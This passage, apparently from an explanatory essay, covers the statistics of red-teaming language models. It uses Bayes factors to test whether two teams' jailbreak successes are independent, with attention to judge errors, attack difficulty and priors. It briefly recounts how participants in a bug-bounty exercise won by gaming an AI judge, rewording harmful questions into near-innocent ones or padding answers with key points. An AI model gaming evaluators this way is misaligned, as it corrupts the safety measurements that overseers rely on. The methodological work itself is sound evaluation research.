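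In the HackerOne exercise, an AI judge compared each answer with a list of key points from an unguarded model's answers. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited this scoring system. Some participants reworded a harmful question until it was nearly innocent, and others got the model to write answers long enough to include many of the key points. If two participants succeeded this way, their agreement partly reflected a weakness in the judge.

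Using a different judge for each team might not remove the problem, because different judges can make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four AI judges with human labels and found that on some kinds of harmful request the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. On responses that all the other judges had misjudged, one judge was right 17% of the time, compared with more than 50% overall. The sample was harder than usual, since another judge had already marked every response as harmful.

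Labelling responses by hand can show how much of an apparent agreement is due to the judge's errors. Chang and colleagues worried that models from the same pretraining run might give nearly identical answers, which the judge would then misscore in the same way. Two of them labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. With their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher for models that shared a pretraining run than for models that didn't, compared with 0.203 higher with the judge's labels for the same responses. The judge's errors may have exaggerated the difference, but they probably don't explain all of it. The hand-labelled estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294.

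### Different rules and different effort

Agreement can also disappear if teams use different judges. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested several judges on 596 human-labelled responses. Three of the judges were general-purpose AI models, which recognised between 6% and 65% of the real successes. Suppose teams A and B succeed on the same 20 attacks, but A's judge recognises 65% of successes and B's only 6%. A would count 13 successes and B about 1, so they could appear to share at most about one.

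Judges may also disagree because they apply different definitions. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six common judging systems. One accepts incomplete or fictional answers if they make useful progress towards the harmful request, while another requires a sufficiently complete answer. In the HackerOne results, nine reports succeeded on more than six of the ten questions when an answer needed half the detail of an unguarded model's to count, but none succeeded on more than five when it needed similar detail.

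Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first is conceptual coherence, meaning that the quantities behind the rates are worth comparing. The second is measurement validity, meaning that the rates measure those quantities well. Validity can fail even with a single judge. In their example, two systems are equally easy to break and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but its verdicts give success rates of 46% and 60% because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. The same could happen to two equally successful red teams with different styles of attack.

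Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of failed coherence is a study that compared GCG with a rival method. The rival generated 392 responses to each prompt and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG generated only one. The study reported success rates of 89% for the rival and 31% for GCG. But a prompt that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better. In their own test on a Llama 2 model, Chouldechova and colleagues tried harmful prompts with no jailbreak 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once.

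Unequal effort can hide agreement between teams in the same way. In a separate invented case, 20 of 100 attacks work half the time and the other 80 work 1% of the time. If both teams try each attack once, each expects 10.8 successes and they expect to share 5.0, well above the 1.2 expected under marginal independence. If B instead tries each attack 392 times while A still tries each once, B succeeds on about 98 of them. The teams then share about 10.8 successes, compared with 10.6 under marginal independence, so the association almost disappears even though the attacks are the same.

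Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to produce a false positive, which Beyer and colleagues warn benefits methods with many tries. In an example from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers repeated the same requests unchanged. The success rate was 100% when they checked only for refusal wording, and 50% when an AI judge assessed the answers.

The best fix is to rescore every team's responses under one rule and compare the teams after the same number of attempts. This only works if the teams kept detailed logs. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the existing records weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

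### Entering the results

A useful table has one row per attempt. Each row lists the team, the exact prompt, the technique, the weakness it is suspected of exploiting, the model version and settings, the try number, and the score under the common rule, with a link to the full response. An analyst can then combine rows at whichever level of matching she chooses.

She must also distinguish an attack that failed from one that nobody tried. Suppose the two invented teams both skip the same 40 of the 100 attacks because they look hopeless, and each succeeds on 20 of the other 60. If the teams are independent on those 60, they should share 20 × 20 / 60, or about 7, successes. Entering the skipped attacks as failures would lower the number expected under independence to 4, and 7 shared successes would look like a sign of dependence. She can avoid this by leaving those cells blank and counting only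 the 60 attacks that both teams tried.

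## Computing the Bayes factor when teams try the same attacks

When two red teams have tried the same attacks, each attack falls into one of four cells. Let a be the number of attacks on which both teams succeeded, b the number on which only team A succeeded, c the number on which only team B succeeded, and d the number on which neither succeeded. The total is n = a + b + c + d. In the running invented example, a = 12, b = 8, c = 8, d = 72 and n = 100.

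The odds ratio, ad/(bc), measures the association in such a table. In the invented example, B's odds of success were 12 to 8 on the attacks that worked for A, and 8 to 72 on the attacks that didn't. Dividing the first by the second gives 13.5, whereas independence would give about 1. But this describes only the 100 attacks in the sample, and two independent teams will sometimes overlap a lot by chance.

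### Two hypotheses with flat priors

The independence model has two unknowns, A's success rate p_A and B's success rate p_B. The probability that both teams succeed on an attack is p_A × p_B, the probability that only A succeeds is p_A × (1 − p_B), and so on. Under dependence, each of the four cells has its own probability, and the only constraint is that the four add up to 1.

Calculating the probability of the data under either hypothesis requires a prior for its unknown parameters. The simplest is a flat prior. Under independence, it makes every value of p_A from 0 to 1 equally probable, and likewise for p_B. Under dependence, it makes every combination of the four cell probabilities equally probable. This prior over the four cells is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior for proportions that add up to 1, with one parameter per cell and all four set to 1. Larger parameters act like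 counts of attacks the analyst has already seen.

The likelihood of each hypothesis is then the probability of the data averaged over its prior, which statisticians call the marginal likelihood. For independence the average splits into one integral per team:

P(data | independence) = ∫ p_A^(a+b) (1 − p_A)^(c+d) dp_A × ∫ p_B^(a+c) (1 − p_B)^(b+d) dp_B

= [(a+b)! (c+d)! / (n+1)!] × [(a+c)! (b+d)! / (n+1)!]

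For dependence, the same kind of average over the four cell probabilities gives

P(data | dependence) = 6 · a! b! c! d! / (n+3)!

Dividing the second result by the first gives the Bayes factor. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, it is

BF10 = 6 · a! b! c! d! · (n+1)² · C(n, a+b) · C(n, a+c) / (n+3)!

The factorials are enormous, but you can check the answer with a pocket calculator. Under dependence with the flat prior, every possible table of 100 attacks is equally probable. There are C(103, 3) = 176,851 such tables, so the invented table has probability 1/176,851. Under independence, A's total is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so a total of 20 has probability 1/101. B's total also has probability 1/101. Given those totals, the probability of exactly 12 shared successes is about 6.8 in a million. Multiplying these three probabilities gives the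 table a probability of about 1 in 1.5 billion under independence. The table is therefore about 8,467 times more probable under dependence.

Averaging over the prior penalises the dependence model for all the cell probabilities that fit the data badly, so having more free parameters doesn't automatically make the Bayes factor favour it. In the invented example, the dependence model spreads its probability over all 176,851 possible tables, most of which look nothing like the observed one.

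### How the sampling plan changes the formula

This formula goes back to a 1974 paper in *Biometrika* by Gunel and Dickey, who derived Bayes factors for tables of any size. Jamil, Ly and colleagues (2016), in *Default "Gunel and Dickey" Bayes factors for contingency tables*, rewrote the results in modern notation and added them to free software. The Bayes factor has four versions, which differ in what the investigators fix before collecting data. The formula above assumes a fixed number of attacks, which suits an ordinary shared test set.

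| Fixed in advance | A design of this kind | BF10 for the invented table |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both teams work through a stream of attacks until the week ends | 11,180 |
| Number of attacks | Both teams try a list of 100 | 8,467 |
| One team's totals | An organiser picks 20 attacks that worked for A and 80 that failed, then gives them to B | 8,715 |
| Both teams' totals | Each team must name exactly 20 of the 100 attacks as its successes | 6,990 |

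The last version is the easiest to understand, though designs like this are rare in practice. If both totals are fixed at 20, the overlap can be anything from 0 to 20, and the flat prior gives each of these 21 values a probability of 1/21. The Bayes factor is 1/21 divided by 6.8 in a million.

Jamil and colleagues say the evidence for dependence shrinks each time the investigators fix something more. The top and bottom rows here follow that pattern, but the middle two reverse it. The flat Dirichlet prior makes each team's success rate a little more probable near 50% than near 0% or 100%. A's total of 20 is therefore slightly less probable under dependence than under independence, which lowers the Bayes factor for dependence by about 3%. If the organiser chose that total, it is no longer evidence, and the reduction disappears.

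The choice of which totals to treat as fixed matters little when the Bayes factor is in the thousands, but it matters more when the evidence is weak. In a simulated table from Jamil and colleagues, with 130 observations and an odds ratio of 2.5, the Bayes factor was about 3.0 with the row and column totals fixed and 9.2 with nothing fixed. Red teams should therefore report who decided the number of attacks, and when.

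### From the Bayes factor to a probability

A reader who gives dependence a prior probability of 0.5 starts at odds of 1 to 1. After seeing the invented table, their odds are 8,467 to 1, a posterior probability of 99.99%. A reader whose prior probability is 0.01 starts at odds of 1 to 99 and ends at 8,467 to 99, or about 86 to 1, a posterior probability of 98.8%. A reader would be undecided after seeing this table only if they had started at odds of about 8,500 to 1 against dependence.

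In *Bayes Factors* (1995), Kass and Raftery proposed a widely used scale on which a Bayes factor from 1 to 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention", 3 to 20 is positive evidence, 20 to 150 is strong, and above 150 is very strong. These labels are conventions, so it is better to quote the number. For example, a value of 18 is "positive" on this scale but "strong" on a rival scale that Jamil and colleagues reproduce, where strong evidence runs from 10 to 30.

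The next table keeps each invented team at 20 successes out of 100 and changes only how many they share.

| Shared successes (invented) | Odds ratio | BF10 | Kass and Raftery's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.7 | positive, for dependence |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.24 | positive, for independence |
| 7 | 2.8 | 1.3 | bare mention |
| 8 | 3.8 | 4.1 | positive, for dependence |
| 9 | 5.1 | 18 | positive, for dependence |
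| 10 | 7.0 | 102 | strong, for dependence |
| 12 | 13.5 | 8,467 | very strong, for dependence |

With a list this short, 8 shared successes, twice the expected 4, are only modest evidence of dependence. But each further shared success multiplies the Bayes factor by more than the one before.

Evidence for independence builds up much more slowly. Four shared successes is exactly what independence predicts, yet the data favour independence by only 1/0.24, or about 4 to 1. With 1,000 attacks, 200 successes each and the predicted 40 shared, the figure would be about 13 to 1. Ten times as many attacks gives only about three times the evidence, because a table that fits independence perfectly also fits very weak dependence almost as well. Jamil and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their simulations. An exercise with 100 attacks can therefore reveal strong dependence, but it provides far too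 little evidence to certify that two teams are independent.

### Changing the prior

Agresti and Hitchcock, in *Bayesian Inference for Categorical Data Analysis*, describe decades of disagreement over "uninformative" priors. Statisticians have proposed setting each Dirichlet parameter to 1, 1/2, or 1 divided by the number of cells. R. A. Fisher, an early critic of Bayesian methods, objected in 1956 that a prior that is flat on one scale isn't flat on another. His objection applies here because a flat prior on the four cell probabilities isn't flat on either team's success rate, as the 3% penalty showed.

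Setting all four parameters to 1/2 fixes that mismatch, because each team's success rate then has a flat prior under both dependence and independence. *Scalable Bayesian nonparametric measures for exploring pairwise dependence* (Filippi, Holmes and Nieto-Barajas, 2016) suggests 1/2 as one default for tables like this. Using 1/2 lowers the Bayes factor for the invented table from 8,467 to about 6,100.

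A sceptic could go further and use a prior that favours weak dependence. Gunel and Dickey's method allows this by raising all the parameters together, but equal parameters also imply success rates near 50%, which would be odd for most red teams. Parameters of 1, 4, 4 and 16 are more sensible. They amount to 25 imaginary attacks, split in the proportions expected from two independent teams with 20% success rates. If the independence model uses the matching prior for each team's success rate, the Bayes factor is about 2,100, which is a quarter of the original figure but still overwhelming evidence.

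Paroli and Consonni (2018), in *Objective Bayesian Comparison of Order-Constrained Models in Contingency Tables*, turn this idea into a routine check. They add imaginary observations that pull the prior towards the simpler hypothesis, vary how many they add, and see whether the conclusion changes. Kass and Raftery also recommend checking how sensitive a conclusion is to the prior. *Intrinsic tests for the equality of two correlated proportions*, a 2007 paper on a related test for paired results, notes that the prior's effect on a Bayes factor doesn't fade as the sample grows, so more data won't make the check unnecessary.

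The check is reassuring for the invented table, but not for every table. Suppose each team succeeds on only 2 of the 100 attacks and they share neither. Success rates this low are realistic, since Gray Swan's against Claude Fable 5.1 was lower still. We would expect independent teams to share 0.04 successes, so finding no overlap is almost no evidence for or against independence. Yet the flat-prior formula gives odds of about 17 to 1 in favour of independence.

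Most of the 17 to 1 evidence for independence comes from the totals. Two totals of 2 are about 5.8 times less probable under the flat Dirichlet prior than under two flat success rates, whichever attacks the teams succeeded on. The remaining factor of 2.9 comes from the lack of overlap. With parameters of 1/2, the evidence for independence drops to about 1.2 to 1, which is much more believable. Good (1976), using mixtures of Dirichlet priors, found in preliminary calculations that the totals alone carry little evidence about independence. With the flat prior and rare successes, they can carry most of it.

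Dablander, Huth and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in medicine in *A Puzzle of Proportions*. In one trial, 15 of 493 women in one group and 13 of 488 in the other lost a pregnancy. A Bayes factor with separate flat priors on the two rates favoured "no difference" by 12.30 to 1, while one with priors on the log odds favoured it by only 1.17 to 1. In a made-up comparison of two groups of 100 with no events at all, the two Bayes factors were 50.75 and 1.40.

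The test in that paper compares two proportions. For red teams, these can be B's success rate on attacks that worked for A and its success rate on attacks that didn't. Dablander and colleagues recommend the version based on log odds as the default. That seems right here when successes are rare, since flat priors give a lot of weight to differences that nobody would expect.

### Why a vague prior favours independence

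A very spread-out prior, which people often choose because it looks cautious, pushes the Bayes factor strongly toward independence. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys-Lindley effect, after Harold Jeffreys and Dennis Lindley.

If the two invented teams share 7 of their 20 successes, the odds ratio is about 2.8. The prior for the natural logarithm of the odds ratio is a normal distribution centred on 0, the value under independence. A standard deviation of 1 puts about 95% of the prior probability on odds ratios between 1/7 and 7. With a normal approximation to the likelihood as well, the Bayes factor is about 1.7, which slightly favours dependence.

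Widening the prior to a standard deviation of 10 puts about a third of the probability on odds ratios above 22,000 or below 1/22,000, where sharing 7 successes out of 20 would be next to impossible. Those values lower the average likelihood under dependence, and the Bayes factor falls to 0.3. With a standard deviation of 100 it is 0.03, or about 34 to 1 in favour of independence, from the same 100 attacks. A wide enough prior would make the Bayes factor favour independence even with 12 shared successes. Paroli and Consonni write that the diffuse prior "wastes" probability in areas too remote from the simpler hypothesis.

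The effect also appears when the prior stays the same and the sample grows. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 1, success rates are 20%, and the result is just significant at the 5% level. With 100 attacks, the Bayes factor favours dependence by about 2 to 1. With 100,000 attacks, it favours *independence* by about 7 to 1, because a barely significant result then corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.04, and most of the prior under dependence is on much larger effects.

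The solution is to choose a prior that reflects how much dependence is plausible between these teams. If two contractors used some of the same public prompts, an odds ratio of 2 or 10 is plausible, but one of a million is not.

### Teams expected to overlap

The direction of the dependence also matters. In the table of overlaps, sharing no successes gave a Bayes factor of 8.7 in favour of dependence. This is reasonable, because two independent teams with 20 successes each would share none only 0.7% of the time. But the dependence is negative, with each team succeeding where the other fails, so reporting it as evidence that the teams copied each other would be misleading.

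When the suspicion is that teams share tools or prompts, the better hypothesis is one-sided, allowing only odds ratios above 1. An analyst can get there by cutting off the half of the prior below 1 and rescaling the rest. The one-sided Bayes factor is then

BF+0 = BF10 × P(odds ratio > 1 | data, dependence) / P(odds ratio > 1 | dependence)

The flat prior gives a probability of 1/2 that the odds ratio is above 1. After 12 shared successes, that probability is almost 1, so the Bayes factor doubles, the most it can increase, to about 16,900. After no shared successes, the probability is only about 0.4%, and a Bayes factor of 8.7 for dependence becomes one of about 14 for independence.

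In that last case, the teams' findings are probably neither independent nor copied, so a one-sided test is only as sound as the reason for ruling out the other direction. Two teams with different specialities, such as one that disguises text and one that invents role-play scenarios, could plausibly succeed on different attacks, so a two-sided test makes more sense for them. The analyst has to choose between the tests before looking at the overlap, because otherwise the doubling exaggerates the evidence for whichever direction the data happened to take.

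### The Savage-Dickey ratio

A second method reaches 8,467 without computing the likelihood under independence. Independence is the special case of dependence in which the probability that both teams succeed equals the product of their success rates. If δ is that probability minus that product, independence means δ = 0. In the invented table, the observed δ is 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08.

Fit only the dependence model, and compare the height of its prior curve for δ at zero with the height of its posterior curve there:

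BF10 = prior density at δ = 0 / posterior density at δ = 0

This is the Savage-Dickey density ratio. If the data make δ = 0 less credible, the posterior density there is lower than the prior density, and the ratio favours dependence. With the flat Dirichlet prior, the prior density at zero is exactly 6. The posterior density there is about 0.00071, and 6 / 0.00071 gives the same 8,467, allowing for rounding. *Bayesian hypothesis testing for psychologists* (Wagenmakers, Lodewyckx and colleagues, 2010) is a tutorial on the method.

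The shortcut gives the Bayes factor we want only if the dependence prior, restricted to cases where δ = 0, matches the prior we wanted for the success rates under independence. It does here, because the restricted prior is flat for both teams. If we had instead measured dependence with the log odds ratio and taken the densities at zero on that scale, which also corresponds to independence, the restricted prior would favour success rates near 50% and the answer would be about 8,970. Both numbers are correct Bayes factors, for slightly different versions of the independence hypothesis.

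The Savage-Dickey ratio is most useful when no formula exists for the Bayes factor. Morey et al. (2011) describe other general ways of computing Bayes factors as often difficult to apply, specific to one problem or unstable, and consider the ratio a welcome exception. An analyst can simulate thousands of values of δ from the posterior, fit a smooth density curve to them and read off its height at zero. Faulkenberry (2018) uses this approach in *A tutorial on generalizing the default Bayesian t-test* and adds the cut-off prior for one-sided tests.

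With two teams, one list of attacks and a Dirichlet prior, computing the Bayes factor requires no simulation. The R function that Morey and Jamil document in *contingencyTableBF* does the calculation directly, with settings for the sampling plan and the prior. A normal prior on the log odds ratio requires numerical integration, which is still easy. Simulation becomes necessary when the model has many unknowns, such as a difficulty for each attack and a skill for each team.

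Simulation can also be necessary when the results aren't just successes and failures. If each team's result were a continuous score for how harmful the model's answer was, an analyst might want a test that could detect dependence of any shape. Kao, Reich and Bondell (2019) built one for continuous data in *A nonparametric Bayesian test of dependence*. Their simulation moves between the independence and dependence models, and the share of time it spends in the dependence model estimates the posterior probability of dependence. Filippi and colleagues used a similar family of models but judged the formal Bayes factor infeasible when there are many pairs of variables to test. They instead sorted the values into groups and ran the Dirichlet test on the resulting tables.

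Simulation estimates the Bayes factor poorly when the evidence is strong. For the invented table, the posterior probability that δ is below zero is only a few in a million, so 10,000 simulated values would almost certainly all be above zero. The estimated height of the posterior curve at zero would then be a guess based on very few nearby values. A sampler that jumps between models has a similar problem, because with even prior odds it would spend only about one step in 8,500 under independence. However, hardly any decision depends on whether the Bayes factor is 5,000 or 15,000.

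### Testing or estimating

Gelman, in *Someone asked* (2017), wrote that he generally hates Bayes factors. The objection associated with him is that exact independence is never true in social science or similar fields. No two groups of people who have read some of the same papers will have an odds ratio of exactly 1. If we already know that the hypothesis is false, there is little point in computing its probability, and it makes more sense to ask how large the dependence is.

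This objection is strong for marginal independence between red teams. Differences in attack difficulty are enough to associate two teams' results, so an odds ratio of exactly 1 would require a coincidence, and accounting for difficulty can reverse the conclusion. Gelman's position is also supported by the fact that Bayes factors are usually much more sensitive to the prior than estimates are. When Dablander and colleagues reanalysed 39 results from medical trials, the two kinds of prior often gave very different Bayes factors but very similar posterior estimates.

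In defense of the Bayes factor, Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2016) argue that it is the right measure of how much the data should change our assessment of the hypotheses. An estimate of the odds ratio doesn't provide that. For example, an interval from 0.3 to 3.3 contains 1, but it doesn't show whether the data have made independence more or less credible.

A second reply is that exact independence can stand in for near-independence. With 100 attacks, no test could distinguish an odds ratio of 1 from 1.05, so it hardly matters that the true value isn't exactly 1. This argument is convincing for small exercises but fails for very large ones.

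Stern (2013), in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses*, defends exact hypotheses as central to science but rejects the Bayes factor as the way to test them. His alternative measures the evidence for an exact hypothesis by how much of the posterior probability belongs to values more credible than any the hypothesis allows. Someone can therefore accept that independence is worth testing without accepting any of the Bayes factors above. However, exact hypotheses are easier to defend in physics than in a comparison of two red teams.

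An analyst can report both the Bayes factor and a posterior interval for the odds ratio. Jamil and colleagues did this for a survey of 715 Danish workers. The Bayes factor for an association between supervisors' and workers' job satisfaction was 373, so there was almost certainly an association. It was moderate, with a 95% posterior interval for the odds ratio of about 1.4 to 2.5, meaning that the odds ratio lies in this range with 95% probability given the model and the data.

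The table gives the same pair of numbers for invented red-team results. It uses the flat Dirichlet prior throughout, and the teams in each row have equal success rates.

| Invented results | BF10 | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks, 20 successes each, 12 shared | 8,467 | 4.2 to 40 |
| 100 attacks, 20 successes each, 4 shared | 0.24 | 0.3 to 3.3 |
| 100 attacks, 2 successes each, none shared | 0.06 | 0.3 to 130 |
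| 100,000 attacks, 20,000 successes each, 4,248 shared | about 1,100 | 1.06 to 1.14 |

In the running example, the Bayes factor and the interval both point to dependence, but the estimated odds ratio of 13.5 is imprecise, and the true value could easily be 5 or 30. With 4 shared successes, the Bayes factor leans towards independence, but the interval still includes an odds ratio of 3, which could matter a good deal to someone counting the two teams as separate evidence.

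In the other two rows, the Bayes factor alone would be misleading. With 2 successes each, the exercise couldn't measure dependence, because the interval covers almost everything from moderate avoidance to near-total overlap, even though a Bayes factor of 0.06 looks like good evidence for independence. With 100,000 attacks, the teams share only 6% more successes than the 4,000 expected under independence, but the Bayes factor is "very strong" evidence for dependence on Kass and Raftery's scale.

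## When some attacks are easier than others

The Bayes factor of 8,467 for the invented table is overwhelming evidence that teams A and B tend to succeed on the same attacks. But two teams with no contact would do the same if some of the 100 attacks worked for almost everyone.

When attacks vary in difficulty, difficulty is a common cause of both teams' results. To allow for it, an analyst has to test whether the results are conditionally independent given difficulty, meaning that they are independent once we know how hard each attack is.

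### Splitting the invented example

Suppose that, before either team started, someone sorted the 100 invented attacks into 24 easy ones and 76 hard ones. The results then came out like this:

| Invented attacks | Both succeed | Only A | Only B | Neither | Shared successes expected under independence | BF10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 easy | 12 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12.0 | 0.57 |
| 76 hard | 0 | 3 | 3 | 70 | 0.1 | 0.085 |
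| All 100 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 72 | 4.0 | 8,467 |

Each team succeeds on 17 of the 24 easy attacks (71%) and on 3 of the 76 hard ones (4%). Among the easy attacks, independent teams would share about 12 successes (17 × 17 / 24), and these teams share 12. The association appears only when we combine the two groups.

The Bayes factors come from the same flat-prior formula as before. For the easy attacks, there are C(27, 3) = 2,925 possible tables, all equally probable under dependence. Under independence, each team's total has probability 1/25, and given those totals, the probability of exactly 12 shared successes is 37.5%. The product of these three probabilities is about 1 in 1,665, so BF10 is 1,665 / 2,925 = 0.57. For the hard attacks, there are 79,079 possible tables, each total has probability 1/77, and the probability of no shared successes given the totals is 88.5%, so BF10 is 0.085.

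If the two groups have separate priors, the joint Bayes factor is the product, 0.57 × 0.085 = 0.048, or about 21 to 1 in favor of conditional independence. Someone who started at even odds would then think dependence about 5% likely.

So the same results are 8,467 to 1 against marginal independence and 21 to 1 in favour of independence given difficulty. These two figures don't conflict, because they are about different hypotheses.

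Splitting the attacks by difficulty doesn't guarantee this outcome. Suppose the counts, in the table's order, had instead been 12, 2, 2 and 8 for the 24 easy attacks and 0, 6, 6 and 64 for the 76 hard ones. The totals for all 100 would be unchanged, but the Bayes factors would be about 102 for the easy attacks and 0.125 for the hard ones, and the joint evidence would be about 13 to 1 for dependence. Difficulty would then explain only part of the overlap.

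The figure of 21 to 1 deserves some suspicion. Most of it comes from the hard attacks, which favour independence by about 12 to 1 even though each team succeeded on only three of them. That 12 is the product of two factors, both of which depend on the prior. A factor of about 3.3 comes from the two low totals, which the flat prior makes less probable under dependence than under independence. The other factor, about 3.5, comes from the lack of overlap. If the true odds ratio among the hard attacks were 5, the teams would still have no successes in common 58% of the time.

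Changing the four prior parameters from 1 to 1/2 lowers the evidence from the hard attacks to about 1.7 to 1. The evidence from the easy attacks rises to about 4 to 1, because this prior puts more weight on dependence stronger than those attacks show. Together they give about 7 to 1, which is still evidence for conditional independence, but modest. There are only 24 easy attacks, so the 95% interval for their odds ratio is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 6.

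The analyst also has to fix the split before seeing the results. Suppose she waited and called an attack "easy" if at least one team had succeeded with it. She would have 28 easy attacks, of which both teams succeeded on 12, only A on 8 and only B on 8. B succeeded on 60% of the attacks that worked for A and 100% of those that didn't, so each team would seem less likely to succeed where the other had. The sorting rule created this pattern by leaving out every attack on which both teams failed.

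### Programs written by people who never met

Software engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. Engineers hoped that separately written programs would fail independently, so that a majority would almost never be wrong at once.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. The students wrote 27 versions of a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Their instructions were not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran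 every version on a million further cases and compared the outputs with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the other 21 were right on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those tests. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

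Contact between the students is an unlikely explanation, since programs from both universities shared faults. Some of the faults were natural mistakes. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but can fail with a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, though they don't claim to have shown this was the cause. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had given them the most trouble.

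This was one small program written mostly by people with little professional experience. Still, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a later partial replication with a different problem also found dependence. The lesson for red teams is that keeping them apart stops them from copying each other but doesn't make their results marginally independent.

### Why varying difficulty produces agreement

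Eckhardt and Lee worked out how much agreement to expect in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), a year before Knight and Leveson published their results. They imagined a large population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input, some share q of that population would write a program that fails on it. This share is near 0 for inputs that nearly everyone handles correctly and higher for tricky ones.

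Now pick two programmers from the population at random, without letting them communicate. On a given input, each of their programs fails with probability q, independently, so both fail with probability q². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = mean of q² = (mean of q)² + variance of q

The first term is what independence predicts. The variance can't be negative, so on average two programs drawn from the same population can't do better than independence. They match it only if q is the same for practically every input.

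Eckhardt and Lee compare this with tossing two coins. Under one condition, each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another, with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely and we don't know which one applies, both coins land tails with probability (0.16 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.26. If the tosses were independent, that probability would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. As with the urn of unknown composition, one result is evidence about the other even though it doesn't affect it.

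To apply the formula to red teams, we replace inputs with attacks and let q be the share of teams that would succeed with a given attack. In the invented example, q is about 0.71 for 24% of the attacks and 0.04 for the rest, so its mean is 0.2 and its variance is about 0.082. The formula gives 0.2² + 0.082 = 0.122, or about 12 shared successes per 100 attacks, compared with 4 under marginal independence.

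The variance adds the same amount to the number of attacks on which both teams fail. Marginal independence predicts 64 of these, and adding 8 gives the 72 in the table. Two teams therefore miss the same attacks more often than you would expect from their success rates, even if they have no contact.

This effect can be very large when success is rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a contrived example with five possible inputs, where a randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If two programs failed independently, both would fail about 0.0034% of the time. In the example, both fail 0.37% of the time, 110 times more often, because nearly all the failures come from two rare inputs on which most programs fail. A low average failure rate is therefore no reason to expect independence. Eckhardt and Lee make the same point with a hypothetical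 distribution in which a program fails on average 2 times in 10,000. If programs failed independently, 5 would be enough to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, but it takes 17 when difficulty varies.

With results from only two teams, a suitable choice of variance can make the formula fit any amount of extra overlap, and many different patterns of difficulty have the same variance. The 12 shared successes fit 24 easy attacks and 76 hard ones. They also fit about 33 attacks that each succeed 60% of the time and 67 that never succeed, or a list of equally difficult attacks on which B copied some of A's work. The four counts can't distinguish these explanations without outside information about which attacks are hard. Only an overlap clearly below the expected 4 would be hard to explain by differences in difficulty, because it would require a negative variance.

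### Teams with different methods

An overlap that low is possible if the teams use different methods. Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programmers come from the same population, so an input that is hard for one is equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop this assumption and let each method have its own pattern of difficulty. If q_A and q_B are the failure probabilities for a given input under methods A and B, then

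P(both fail) = (mean of q_A) × (mean of q_B) + covariance of q_A and q_B

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if they tend to be easy for the other, and the programs then fail together less often than independent programs would.

Suppose, in a separate example, that 50 of 100 attacks disguise the text of a request and 50 use role play. Team A specialises in disguise and succeeds on 35% of those attacks and 5% of the role-play ones. Team B specialises in role play, with the rates reversed. Each team succeeds on 20% overall, as in the running example. They should share 100 × 0.35 × 0.05, or about 1.8, successes instead of 4. They should both fail on about 62 attacks instead of 64, so together they succeed on slightly more attacks than two independent teams would.

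Negative covariance may be rare in practice. Littlewood and colleagues report a positive correlation in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and a negative one in another experiment, which they call rather contrived. They think that different methods will usually have positively correlated difficulties, and that nobody could currently justify assuming otherwise for a real system. They advise measuring the dependence rather than assuming any particular level of it. I expect positive correlation between red teams too, since some requests are probably hard to get past the safeguards whatever the technique.

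Littlewood and colleagues note that a second method can be very different from the first and still be a poor choice if it is much less reliable. If a red team uses unusual techniques that almost never work, its findings overlap little with other teams' findings, but it adds few new ones.

### Correlated errors between language models

Some red teams now use AI models to write attacks or judge the results, so two teams can find the same attacks easy or hard because their models do. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. Their data came from 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, 71 models answering 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and 20 models rating 1,800 pairings of a résumé and a job description.

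Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues avoided this by looking only at questions that both models got wrong and counting how often they chose the same wrong answer. On HELM, the average pair of models agreed 60% of the time, while random guessing among each question's three wrong answers would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

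Models agreed more often if they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture, or were more accurate. In Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM, two models from different companies agreed about 60% of the time if both had average accuracy, and about 74% if both were one standard deviation above average. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. These models are old now, but if the pattern has continued, two red teams that each pick the best available model as their attacker may get less variety than they expect.

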